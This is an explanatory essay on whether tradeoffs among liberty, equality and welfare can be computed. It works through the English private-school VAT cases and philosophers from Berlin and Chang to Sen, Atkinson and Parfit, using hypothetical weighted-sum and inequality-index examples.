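# Value incommensurability and whether tradeoffs between liberty, equality and welfare have computable answers

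## What does it mean to say that liberty, equality and welfare cannot be put on one scale?

In moral and political philosophy, value incommensurability concerns choices between options that offer different kinds of value, where neither option seems better but the two do not seem equally good. Many political choices may be of this kind. For example, a law that makes people more equal may restrict what some of them can do, and either effect may make people's lives better or worse overall. Philosophers disagree about whether such choices have right answers, and about whether anyone could calculate those answers, as a borrower can calculate which of two loans is cheaper.

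### Should the state ban fee-paying schools?

Whether to ban fee-charging schools is a choice of this sort. Private schools teach 6.5% of children in England, according to evidence in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *BYL & Anor, R (on the application of) v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2026). Parliament has not banned them, but since January 2025 it has charged value added tax (VAT) on their fees, which raises the fees by 20% where a school passes on the whole tax. Religious families and schools challenged the tax as a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, lost twice and went to the UK Supreme Court. The court's case page for *R (on the application of Emmanuel School (Derby) Limited)* (2026) lists the hearing for 1 and 2 December 2026.

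A side issue in *ALR and others v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2025) was whether a state could ban private schooling altogether without breaching the Convention. Counsel for the government argued that it could. The High Court disagreed, because the Convention's right to education includes a freedom to set up private schools, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court. A ban would therefore be unlawful under the Convention as British courts now read it. This doesn't settle whether a ban would be a good idea, since countries can amend treaties or leave them.

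A ban would most clearly reduce parents' liberty, and some parents would lose much more than others. Many would lose a better chance of a good university place for their children. Charedi families, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, would lose almost all access to a Charedi education at school. The Court of Appeal's summary of *BYL* (2026) repeats the High Court's finding that almost no state school offers one. Charedi schools typically charge less than £100 a week. These families could still legally teach their children at home. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, observes that few Americans want to ban all private schools, and that Americans do not let the government pull rich children out of them to improve weak schools elsewhere.

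The case for a ban on private schools rests mainly on equality of opportunity. Brighouse (2004) uses a demanding version of this idea, which requires children's prospects to be entirely independent of their parents' resources. In *How Not to Defend Private Schools*, the political theorist Adam Swift objects that British private schools help well-off parents pass on their advantages. He argues that one child's better education, unlike one person's better car, makes other people's worth less, because children compete for university places and jobs. Swift would accept some loss of academic excellence to distribute education more fairly. But he does not put equality of opportunity above everything else, because making children's chances wholly independent of their parents would require the state to police family life so closely that few people would want children. Even under a ban, well-off parents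 could still help their children in other ways, such as hiring private tutors or buying a house near a good state school.

It is hard to tell whether a ban would raise or lower total welfare, meaning everyone's welfare added together. Private schools have 636,000 pupils, according to the High Court's judgment. After a ban the state would have to find places for most of them, and it would lose the £1.6 billion a year that the government expects from the tax. State schools already have some room. *Private school slump 'offsetting' state sector falling rolls* (Dyson, 2026) reports that primary school rolls fell from 4.56 million in 2019 to 4.33 million this year, and that pupils leaving private schools have offset part of the fall in state classrooms. On the other hand, Swift claims that private schools draw off affluent children and parents and so lower standards for everyone else. If he is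 right, more than nine in ten children would gain from a ban. The effect on total welfare depends on the size of that gain, which he does not estimate.

Suppose a ban on private schools would reduce parents' liberty somewhat, bring children's chances somewhat closer together and raise total welfare a little. It is not obvious whether to impose it. The Labour politician Anthony Crosland recommended absorbing private schools into the state system for the sake of equal opportunity, but showed little interest in doing so once he became education minister in 1965. According to PEPF, a British forum on private education, he had come to think that parents should be free to pay.

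### What each value can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "liberty". Liberty as non-interference depends on how far other people, including the state, stop someone from acting, so a ban clearly reduces parents' liberty. Liberty as self-mastery is the capacity to direct one's own life, so a school that widened a girl's outlook could add to her liberty even if her parents disliked the school. Liberty as non-domination means that nobody holds arbitrary power over a person, whether or not they use it. People who hold this view will worry about a state that controls every school, and perhaps about parents too. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* describes parental rights as rights over other people, who have no realistic way to leave.

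Equality can mean equal resources, prospects, welfare or standing. To equalise resources for schooling, Swift suggests giving every child a voucher of equal value, which private schools would have to accept as full payment. Schools with too many applicants would allocate places by lottery. Swift would think it fairer still to give poor children larger vouchers, to make up for their disadvantages outside school. That goes beyond equal resources for schooling towards equal prospects. A believer in equality of welfare would go further, until people's lives went equally well. Equality of standing concerns how citizens treat one another. A separate school for the elite might damage it even if that school spent no more per pupil than nearby schools.

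Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Some philosophers identify it with happiness. Others identify it with getting what one wants, so the parents' thwarted wishes count as a loss even if their children turn out happy. Still others think certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. On this view, the loss of Greek lessons could count against a ban even for pupils who were glad to drop Greek.

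### Values, options and scales

Liberty is an abstract value, while a ban, the VAT charge and Swift's vouchers are options that each carry some amount of several values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options bearers of value. Whether liberty matters more than equality is therefore a different question from whether this ban is better than that tax. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) illustrates the difference with an emergency-room doctor. Human life seems obviously more important than the pleasure of a good meal. Yet in Chang's view, a doctor who could save more lives by working twenty hours a day makes no mistake about value if she works sixteen and spends some of the difference on fine dinners. A ranking of abstract values would not settle her choice or a legislature's.

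Chang also holds that one option can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration, just as one stick can be greater than another only in a respect such as length or mass. The VAT charge is better than a ban for revenue, because closed schools collect no tax. A ban is probably better for equality of opportunity, because the figures available to the government suggested that 94% of private pupils would stay where they were under the VAT charge. The dispute is about which policy is better in a wider respect, such as justice or the public good, to which liberty, equality and welfare all contribute. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think a bare notion of goodness can serve as the covering consideration. Even so, someone who calls the ban "better" may mean better for revenue, for fairness or overall, and the listener needs to know which.

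Comparisons can also be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal comparison gives only the order, while a cardinal one also gives the distances in units, as a thermometer does. Judges in the United Kingdom have to work with both when a measure limits a protected right, because at the last stage of their test they must decide whether the severity of its effects on people outweighs the importance of its objective. In *BYL*, the Court of Appeal had a cardinal figure for one side, since exempting schools that charged less than £7,690 a year would have cost the Treasury about £30 million annually. It had no units for the prospect that some Charedi families could no longer afford the schooling their convictions called for. After considering the risk of tax avoidance and the option of home schooling, the judges reached the ordinal conclusion that the objective outweighed the impact.

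The lack of a common unit does not by itself show that liberty, equality and welfare cannot be weighed against each other. The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it describes lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both, yet the diagonal is longer than the side.

Philosophers have since used the word in several ways. Chang reserves it for values that share no cardinal unit, as she did in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject. Isaiah Berlin, she reports, applied it to values that people cannot fully realize together, as when justice requires a punishment and mercy a pardon. A ban can force a choice between liberty and equality in Berlin's sense and still be clearly right or clearly wrong. Raz treated "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy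 distinguishes them, which is more useful for political choices. In its usage, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only such relations, the two words apply to the same cases. Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, parity, and if she is right, two options can be incommensurable and still comparable.

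### From several values to one number

Value monism is the view that there is one basic value, usually welfare, and that other values matter as means to it or parts of it. Jeremy Bentham took that value to be pleasure. He would have judged a school ban by the pleasure and pain it caused, and parents' liberty would have mattered only insofar as it affected that pleasure and pain. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another.

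Pluralism is a different claim from incommensurability, since a pluralist can believe that liberty and equality are separate values with a definite rate of exchange between them. Comparisons can also be hard under monism. Some philosophers find irreducibly different aspects within pleasure itself, such as the rush of hearing good news and the slow contentment of an afternoon on the beach.

A government could leave private schools untaxed, tax their fees, replace the fees with equal vouchers, or ban the schools. A complete ranking of these policies orders every pair as better, worse or equal, and a partial ranking leaves some pairs unordered. Comparability is the thesis that, of any two options that can be assessed for a value, one is at least as good as the other. If this is true, the correct ranking is complete. But a partial ranking can be enough for a decision. If the vouchers are better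 than the other three policies, the government can choose them without ranking the tax against the ban.

A weighting is a rule for how much of one value offsets a loss of another. The simplest kind multiplies the change in each value by a fixed number and adds up the results:

V = (*a* × liberty) + (*b* × equality) + (*c* × welfare)

Suppose a ban would change liberty by −4, equality of opportunity by +5 and total welfare by +1 compared with the present law (these figures are hypothetical). If all three weights are 1, the sum is +2 and the ban ranks higher. If the weight on liberty is 2, the sum is −8 + 5 + 1 = −2 and the present law ranks higher. This weighted sum, V, is a scalar objective, meaning a single number computed from all the values at stake that an optimizer maximizes. An optimizer is any person or program that searches for the option with the highest score. A scalar objective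 always gives a complete ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Computing the sum requires a cardinal scale for each value, and the weights are meaningful only relative to the units of those scales. If we measure liberty in units half as large without also halving its weight, the −4 becomes −8 and the verdict reverses, although nothing has changed in the schools. An ordinal finding, such as that a ban is worse for liberty and better for equality, is not enough to compute a sum.

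### Four ways to lack a computable answer

People who deny that the school question has a computable answer may mean that there is no fact to compute. If a ban is neither better nor worse than the present law, and the two are not equally good, then a program that has to print "better", "worse" or "equal" will be wrong whatever it prints. Other philosophers attribute the problem to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and if the ban is one of them, it may be neither true nor false that the ban is better.

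Or there may be a fact that nobody can know. Some of our ignorance is about cause and effect, such as whether private schools depress standards elsewhere, and better data might resolve it. The correct weight for parents' liberty, if there is one, is harder to discover because no survey or experiment measures it directly. A philosopher can believe that the weight exists while doubting that anyone will ever find it.

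A third possibility is that an answer exists but cannot be calculated. Mathematicians call a problem computable when some finite procedure gives the right answer in every case, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some problems are not. This strict sense has little bearing on a short list of options. For four school policies, a computer could simply print a table of the six correct pairwise comparisons, but someone would first have to learn what they are. Practical limits matter much sooner. If Parliament can keep or strike out each clause of a hundred-clause bill, the bill has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or more than 10³⁰. If the clauses affect one another, so that one must score each version separately, a machine that scored a billion billion versions a second would need about 40,000 years.

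Finally, someone might know the right answer but have no right to impose it. The High Court judges in the VAT case said that it was not their function to assess the merits of the policy. Parliament had broad discretion to balance the interests of families the tax would hurt against those of people who might gain from the spending. Even if the judges had been certain that Parliament had struck the wrong balance, they would have had to dismiss the claims as long as its choice fell within that discretion.

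## Why have pluralists held that these values cannot be ranked?

Isaiah Berlin made the best-known case for pluralism. He argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) that political questions arise because people disagree about ends. If people agreed about ends, the only questions left would be about means, and these are technical questions "capable of being settled by experts or machines". Berlin returned to the subject in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988).

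On the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, his editor observes that Berlin persuades by repetition more than by explicit logical steps. But the lecture and the address do contain an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. There are many ultimate ends, meaning things that people pursue for their own sake. Liberty and equality are two of them.
2. Some ultimate ends conflict, so no society can fully realize them all.
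3. Choosing between them therefore involves a real loss, even when the choice is right.
4. No formula settles how much of one end to give up for another.

Berlin thought that people can understand ultimate ends they reject, so he did not regard these ends as matters of taste. He could see what the ancient Greeks lived for without wanting to live that way himself. He used "relativism" for the attitude that ends are like a preference for coffee or champagne, about which there is nothing more to say. He also thought that the number of ends is limited. If a man's only reason for worshipping trees was that they are made of wood, Berlin would not know what he meant.

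Berlin got the idea of conflict from Machiavelli, who admired the Roman Republic and thought that only bold, worldly citizens could build another like it. Ruthless men would trample citizens who practised Christian humility, so a society has to choose between Roman and Christian morality. Berlin's example of conflict between liberty and equality is that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs".

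### Do liberty and equality really conflict?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that liberty and equality conflict. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he distinguished freedom, the ability to do what one wants without government interference, from liberty, the part of that freedom that a government would be wrong to take away. A law against murder reduces freedom but not liberty, because nobody has a right to kill. Dworkin argued similarly that if justice requires the state to redistribute some of a rich man's income, the man has no right to keep that money, so the tax does not reduce his liberty.

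Dworkin thought that governments must show equal concern for everyone's fate and respect each person's responsibility for their own life. He looked for accounts of liberty and equality that meet both demands, and on such accounts the two values cannot conflict. He thought that the best account of each value supports the others, but he was not a value monist, because he did not reduce liberty to equality or either of them to welfare.

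On this view, if justice requires a ban on private schools, parents never had a right to buy their children a head start, and a ban would not reduce their liberty. If parents do have that right, a ban is unjust, and equality, properly understood, does not require it.

Berlin had rejected this kind of move in 1958, writing that "Liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice." Someone who gives up freedom to reduce inequality may be doing the right thing, and the gain in justice may compensate for it, but the freedom is still lost. In the New York Review of Books address, he added that people who promise a world without such conflicts have changed the meanings of the words.

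The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who died in 2003, made a similar objection to earlier versions of Dworkin's view in essays such as "From Freedom to Liberty" (2001). Williams pointed out that people who lose a political argument can accept the other side's authority to pass a law and still resent the law as a loss of liberty. If Dworkin tells them that they have lost nothing, because liberty correctly defined never covered what they wanted to do, he is using a definition to dismiss their loss. Williams thought that citizens who must keep living together need an idea of liberty that makes sense of the losers' complaint.

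Williams seems right about the Charedi families, who would lose their schools even if a ban were just. Dworkin has a point about murder, though, because few people think a legislature should count the murderer's lost freedom against a law banning murder. But Dworkin's view doesn't make the school question much easier. A legislator would first have to decide what parents have a right to, and people who weigh liberty and equality differently will probably disagree about that too.

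### Does conflict rule out a ranking?

Even if Berlin is right that liberty and equality conflict, it doesn't follow that nobody can rank the options. Suppose every policy gets a score from 0 to 10 for liberty and another for equality, and the two scores can't add up to more than 10, so no policy can get full marks for both. Policies can then be ranked by multiplying their two scores. A policy with 5 and 5 gets 25, and a policy with 8 and 2 gets 16. This ranking is complete because every policy gets a number, even though the top policy gives up half of each value.

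Multiplying may well be the wrong rule, but the example shows that a complete ranking is consistent with conflict and loss. Berlin would therefore need a reason beyond steps 1 to 3 to establish that there is no ranking.

Berlin ranked some options himself. He noted that we restrict freedom when we force children to be educated and forbid public executions, and that we defend these policies on the ground that ignorance and cruel pleasures are worse than the restraint. In 1988 he wrote that people can balance competing claims in concrete situations, that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering, and that utilitarian solutions probably do more good than harm. This suggests that step 4 denies only that there is a general formula. A sensible judge might see that one option is better in a particular case, even if nobody could write down a rule for calculating the answer in every case.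 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* says that his account of pluralism has many ambiguities, and this seems to be one of them.

Berlin gives some reasons for going further. He claims that putting all values on one scale is inconsistent with our knowledge that we are free agents, because it makes moral decision "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". But people can know which option is better and freely choose the other, as many smokers do. He also argues from history, citing Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, that people who believe in a final answer to society's problems will think no sacrifice too great to reach it. This is a good reason to distrust politicians who say they have the correct ranking, but it is not evidence that no correct ranking exists.

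The feeling of loss can make options seem harder to rank than they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin replied that this feeling often shows only that what we give up is irreplaceable. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one scoop of vanilla misses nothing, but if she chooses them over a scoop of chocolate, she may miss the chocolate even if she clearly prefers the vanilla. Similarly, a supporter of a school ban could regret what Charedi families would lose and still be sure that the ban was better overall.

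Terrible losses can also occur when only one kind of value is at stake. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Her two options may simply be equally bad.

Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, sees a closer link between irreplaceability and incommensurability. He imagines a world in which people could replace everything, including one another, at no cost, so nobody would have reason to be attached to any particular person or thing. Reiff thinks morality as we know it presupposes widespread incommensurability. In his view, this presupposition is neither true nor false, and we accept it because morality is useful. Griffin's ice cream looks like a problem for Reiff, since the chocolate is irreplaceable but ranked below the vanilla. Reiff insists that counterexamples alone cannot defeat his argument, and that a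 critic must also explain where the reasoning goes wrong.

Other pluralists argue that the values are too different in kind to be ranked. Chang tests this idea with Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, a very bad painter she made up. If Mozart and Michelangelo were incomparable in creativity because music and painting are so different, then Mozart and Talentlessi would be incomparable too. But Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi. Liberty and equality can also be compared when much more is at stake on one side. In another of Chang's examples, liberty of thought is worth more than equal access to good coffee. So a difference in kind does not by itself make options unrankable. It is harder to say whether a school ban is better than the present law, because a lot is at stake on both sides.

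### Refusing to name a price

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that some goods, by their nature, cannot be compared in value with money. In chapter 13 of *The morality of freedom* (1986), he considers someone who is offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Yet many of them would take a better-paid job far away from the people they love.

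Raz explains the difference by what each act symbolizes. Work and companionship are both parts of a life, and people may balance them as they choose. Taking cash to stay away from someone shows a lack of loyalty. Social conventions determine which acts have this meaning, and Raz thinks the same conventions partly define what it is to be a spouse or friend.

Such a refusal must rest on some belief about how companionship compares with money. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reads Raz as finding that belief by elimination. It can't be that money is better or that the two are equally good, since neither belief would express a high regard for companionship. If companionship were better, people should be willing to buy it, and they are not. Anyone who gave it up for wealth would also be acting against reason, and Raz doesn't think so. That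 leaves the belief that companionship and money are incomparable. Raz concludes that this belief "is itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, people who say that money matters more to them than friends are making no mistake, but they are incapable of having friends.

Chang finds it hard to believe Raz's claim that people can have friends only if they think friendship and money are incomparable. She thinks a good friend can believe that a friendship is worth more than a dollar. Many people have never considered whether the two are comparable, and it would be odd if their answer determined whether they had ever had friends. Nor can believing them incomparable express a higher regard for friendship, because money would be equally incomparable with friendship. She suspects that Raz's argument is appealing partly because "incomparable" also has a looser meaning, as when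 a critic calls a pianist's performance "incomparable" to say that it is far better than the rest.

An ordinary ranking could explain the refusals too. Someone might put avoiding a direct exchange of companionship for money first, companionship second and money third. Raz admits that this ranking fits how people choose, but he denies that it reflects what they think, because most of us do not condemn people who give up friendship for money. Chang answers that such people are sometimes mistaken. For instance, a man who had all the necessities but no friends, and could acquire friends as easily as luxuries, would be wrong to choose the luxuries. She also doubts that people object to every direct purchase of a priceless good, since she would gladly give up her toaster oven to save a stranger's life.

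Chang proposes that some friendships are "emphatically better" than money. Her friendship with Eve, for example, is better than a million dollars or any larger sum. But she would rather have the million than her slightly awkward acquaintance with the local butcher. If she is right, someone who refuses to sell a close friend may still have a definite ranking of friendship and money.

Some people might extend Raz's argument to political freedoms, since a government that offered citizens cash for their votes would probably meet the same indignation. But most policies do not trade liberty for cash so directly. The tax on school fees is more like the distant job, where Raz allows people to strike a balance. Equality is also not a commodity, so a voter who gives up some liberty for it does not thereby show contempt for liberty.

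### Comparisons that serve no purpose

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it. On her view, if there is no good reason to compare the overall value of two things, it is neither true nor false that one is better. Anderson calls such goods incommensurable, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "indeterminate" would be more accurate.

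Anderson thinks that ranking every work of art in the world would be foolish, and that some choices, such as what to do on a free Sunday afternoon, are best left to mood. Chang replies that a comparison can seem silly in general and still be useful to someone, such as the judge of a youth art contest who has to compare a bad poem with some subway graffiti. A diner may choose a dessert on a whim and still have a good reason to compare the desserts, for instance if one is more nutritious. Anderson's examples are also unlike most political choices. A parliament voting on a school ban, for example, has an obvious use for knowing whether the ban would be better than the present law.

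A case with more serious implications for politics involves a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and that it would be incoherent to compare the overall value of her mother's life with that of the friendship. In Anderson's terms, goods of this kind have a status rather than a weight. She holds that the right principles give each good its due and do not maximize a total.

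Chang objects that Anderson assumes comparison requires a common unit and a duty to maximize, when it requires neither. This seems right, but it doesn't refute much of Anderson's point about status, which Chang calls interesting as a claim about practical reason. If Anderson is right about status, Parliament might be able to judge that a ban is better or worse than the present law, but a weighted sum could be the wrong way to reach that judgment. With fixed weights, a large enough rise in total welfare would outweigh any loss of liberty, even if Parliament had ignored what it owed to the families who lost their schools.

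## Can the case for equality be reduced to welfare?

Value monists can avoid weighing equality against welfare if equality matters only because of its effect on people's welfare. Parliament could then estimate welfare without counting equality separately. The main argument for this view is that an extra pound usually adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's.

### Why equal incomes might produce the most welfare

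Economists call this effect diminishing marginal utility, where "utility" is welfare expressed as a number and "marginal utility" is the extra welfare someone gets from one more unit of income. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1883), Henry Sidgwick took from Bentham the propositions that more wealth generally makes its owner happier and that happiness grows less than in proportion to wealth. He concluded that a society gets more satisfaction from its wealth by dividing it more equally, provided that the division does not change total wealth, population size or the happiness people get from other sources.

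Suppose Ann and Bob share 100 units of income, and the welfare of each is the natural logarithm of their income. If they get 50 each, their total welfare is ln 50 + ln 50 = 7.82. If Ann gets 90 and Bob gets 10, it is ln 90 + ln 10 = 6.80. The rate at which extra income adds to a person's welfare is 1 divided by their income, so in the second case a small amount of extra income adds about nine times as much to Bob's welfare as to Ann's. Moving income from Ann to Bob raises the total until they have 50 each.

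The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), imagined handing out wealth in small amounts, each to whoever would get the most pleasure from it. People with the same capacity for pleasure end up with equal shares, but people with a greater capacity end up with more. Edgeworth accepted this result. He thought capacity for pleasure rises with evolution and that we can already roughly tell who has more.

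Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, used the same result as an objection. Suppose Bob has a disability and gets half as much welfare as Ann from any given income, so his welfare is ½ ln(income). To maximize the total, we have to equalize marginal utility:

1 / (Ann's income) = ½ / (Bob's income)

Ann's income must therefore be twice Bob's, so she gets 67 and he gets 33. With equal incomes, Bob's welfare was 1.96 and Ann's was 3.91. Maximizing the sum widens the gap, giving Bob 1.75 and Ann 4.20. To make their welfare equal, we would have to give Bob about 90 of the 100 units.

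Sen does not claim that every disability has this effect. If Bob had to spend half his income on care, his welfare might be the logarithm of the other half. His marginal utility would then be the same as Ann's at every income, so the best split would still be 50/50. Sen argues that utilitarians favour equality only if people's marginal utilities happen to be the same at equal incomes, which he calls "egalitarianism by serendipity".

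### When nobody knows who gains most

Abba Lerner tried to defend equal incomes without assuming that people are alike. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), he argued that people may differ in their capacity for satisfaction, but we have no way to find out who has more. Suppose we know that either Ann or Bob gets half as much welfare from income as the other, but not which. If we split the income 67/33 in favor of the person we guess gets more, total welfare is 0.08 higher than under an equal split when we are right and 0.26 lower when we are wrong. If we are equally likely to be right or wrong, an equal split gives higher expected welfare. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant". George Stigler, reviewing the book in the same year, complained of "an obsolete hedonism and a dubious probability theory".

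Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, showed that Lerner could replace the dubious probabilities with the assumption that income is unrelated to capacity for satisfaction. If we group people by capacity, each group has the same average income. Within a group, moving a dollar from someone richer to someone poorer raises total satisfaction, so everyone in the group should have the same income. Since average income is the same in every group, everyone in society should have the same income.

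But Friedman thought the argument discredited its own premise. Suppose someone invented a way to measure capacity for satisfaction and found a hundred Americans who were enormously efficient "pleasure machines". To maximize total satisfaction, the government might have to give each of them ten thousand times as much income as the next most efficient person. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this. He concluded that equality seemed "much the more fundamental" of the two aims.

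Lerner could reply that nobody has such a device, but that doesn't help with Sen's case. People can often see that someone has a disability, and may have good evidence that extra money would do less for that person.

### What equality costs

Redistribution can also reduce the amount there is to share. Sidgwick worried that poorer people would work less if their incomes rose, that the rich would save less, leaving less money for new machinery, and that talented people would have less reason to work hard. He also feared that art and learning would suffer, since they had depended on a leisured class. He thought these objections were much stronger against sudden equalization than against gradual change.

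Lerner accepted the need to compromise between equality and incentives. Friedman suggested that training people and taxing inheritances might do less damage than redistributing income directly. A utilitarian would make each transfer only if it helped the gainers more than it hurt the losers, counting any lost output.

How much loss is worth accepting depends on how fast marginal utility falls. Suppose equalizing Ann's income of 90 and Bob's income of 10 shrank their total income from 100 to 60, leaving each with 30. If both have logarithmic utility, their total welfare would be the same as before (ln 90 + ln 10 = ln 30 + ln 30 ≈ 6.80). So equalizing would increase welfare as long as it destroyed less than 40% of their total income.

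Anthony Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, built an index from this kind of comparison. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. His index is the percentage by which that income falls short of the mean. The calculation requires a number for aversion to inequality, usually written ε:

equivalent income = (average of income^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

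When ε is 1, this formula does not work, and the equivalent income is the geometric mean instead. For incomes of 90 and 10, the mean is 50 and the results are:

| Aversion (ε) | Equivalent income | Cost of inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20% |
| 1 | 30 | 40% |
| 2 | 18 | 64% |

This distribution is better than one in which both people have 25 if aversion is 1, because 30 is more than 25, but worse if aversion is 2, because 18 is less than 25. Atkinson found that the ranking of countries by inequality was also highly sensitive to the level of aversion chosen.

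### Can we measure how fast marginal utility falls?

A utilitarian might say that ε is an empirical fact, because it is just the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) compared people's incomes with their reported happiness in more than 50 countries. Its six surveys gave estimates from 1.19 to 1.34, and 1.26 when combined. Across 158 British and American studies, most of which infer the elasticity from how people spread their spending over time, the average is 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. For incomes of 90 and 10, the cost of inequality would be 49% with an elasticity of 1.26 and 57% with 1.61.

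Other methods disagree much more. Groom and Maddison (2019) explain in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* that cost-benefit analysts commonly use one number for attitudes to risk, to inequality and to spreading consumption over time. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people about hypothetical choices of these kinds and about altruism. The median answers implied values from 0.6 to 13.2, with the highest coming from the questions about altruism. A unit of income is worth almost four times as much to someone with 10 as to someone with 90 if the value is 0.6, and about four trillion times as much if it is 13.2.

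In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that more data alone cannot settle the matter. Choices reveal which option a person prefers, but not how much it improves their life. Someone who turns down a fair bet might get little from extra money, or might just dislike risk. Happiness surveys avoid this problem only if the step from 4 to 5 on the scale is as large as the step from 7 to 8, and equally large for everyone.

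Some philosophers, including John Broome, answer that preferences about risk do measure welfare, because they assume that a gamble is worth its average welfare to the person who faces it. This assumption makes the elasticity measurable, but people's choices do not establish it. Some analysts, including the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), want governments to apply different weights to gains at different incomes. Hammitt concludes that analysts must use judgment to choose these weights.

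### Giving priority to the worse off

Even a perfect measure of welfare would not answer Sen's objection, because his example already assumes we know how much welfare Ann and Bob get. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991) discusses a similar case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though other considerations could outweigh this.

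One explanation is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Prioritarians apply a second discount after diminishing marginal utility. An extra pound adds less to a rich person's welfare, and an extra unit of welfare also counts for less if the person already has a lot of it. To calculate social welfare, they put each person's welfare through a function that rises ever more slowly, then add up the results. Different functions give Sen's Bob very different incomes:

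| What we do with Ann's and Bob's welfare | Bob's income | Ann's income |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum | 33 | 67 |
| Maximize the sum of the logarithms | 50 | 50 |
| Minimize the sum of the reciprocals | 61 | 39 |
| Make their welfare equal | 90 | 10 |

The middle two rows are both prioritarian, so prioritarians have to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off, and they can't settle this by measuring Ann's or Bob's welfare. They also need more information than utilitarians, who can maximize the sum knowing only how much each person would gain or lose. Prioritarians must also know how well off each person is to begin with.

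Prioritarianism is a form of welfarism, the view that how good a policy is depends only on the welfare of individuals. So a prioritarian can reduce the case for equality to welfare without reducing it to total welfare.

### Gains to one person and losses to another

The philosopher John Rawls objected to adding up different people's welfare at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." One person can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer and another benefit. When we move Sen's pair from equal incomes to 67/33, Ann gains 0.29 and Bob loses 0.20. The total rises by about 0.08, but nobody experiences that net gain, and Bob gets no compensation for his loss.

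Utilitarians can reply that they do distinguish between people, since they count each person's welfare separately and equally. And since almost every policy makes someone worse off, a government that refused to weigh one person's gain against another's loss could hardly do anything. Rawls himself would make well-off people give up income to help the worst off. His objection is therefore a better reason to care who bears a loss than to refuse to weigh losses against gains.

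Prioritarians care who bears a loss, but Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that they also overlook the difference between tradeoffs within one life and tradeoffs between people. In their example, a person has an even chance of developing a slight or a severe impairment, and must choose now between a treatment that helps only with the first and one that helps only with the second. If the expected benefits are equal, she can reasonably be indifferent. A prioritarian doctor would favour the treatment for the severe impairment, even though nobody else's interests are at stake. Prioritarians can accept this and say that a benefit matters more when a person is badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off.

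### Equality as a relationship

Relational egalitarians care mainly about equality of standing. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, has argued that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals.

Parfit would say that relational egalitarianism is a view about the effects of inequality. To set those effects aside, he imagines a world whose two halves do not know about each other. In one version, half the people have a welfare of 100 and half have 200, while in another, everyone has 140. Nobody in the first version can feel inferior to people they have never heard of, or take orders from them, so a relational egalitarian need not object to the gap. Someone who still thinks the first version worse, despite its higher average, seems to value equality for itself.

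It is less clear whether relational equality reduces to welfare. A utilitarian can count any misery that subordination causes. But Parfit notes that we may think it bad for people to be servile even if they are content and get everything they want. A welfarist can include equal standing among the things that make a life go well. The tradeoff would then fall within welfare, but someone would still have to decide how much equal standing matters compared with, say, a longer life.

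### Levelling down

Parfit also considers people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom he calls telic egalitarians. His best-known argument against them is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if sighted people lost their sight and became as badly off as the blind, even though this would help nobody. Parfit finds it hard to believe that this would be better in any way.

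A ban on private schools would probably not be a pure case of levelling down. If Swift is right that children compete for university places, worse schooling for private pupils would improve other children's chances. The levelling-down objection would apply more clearly to a ban that spoiled some children's enjoyment of music and benefited nobody else.

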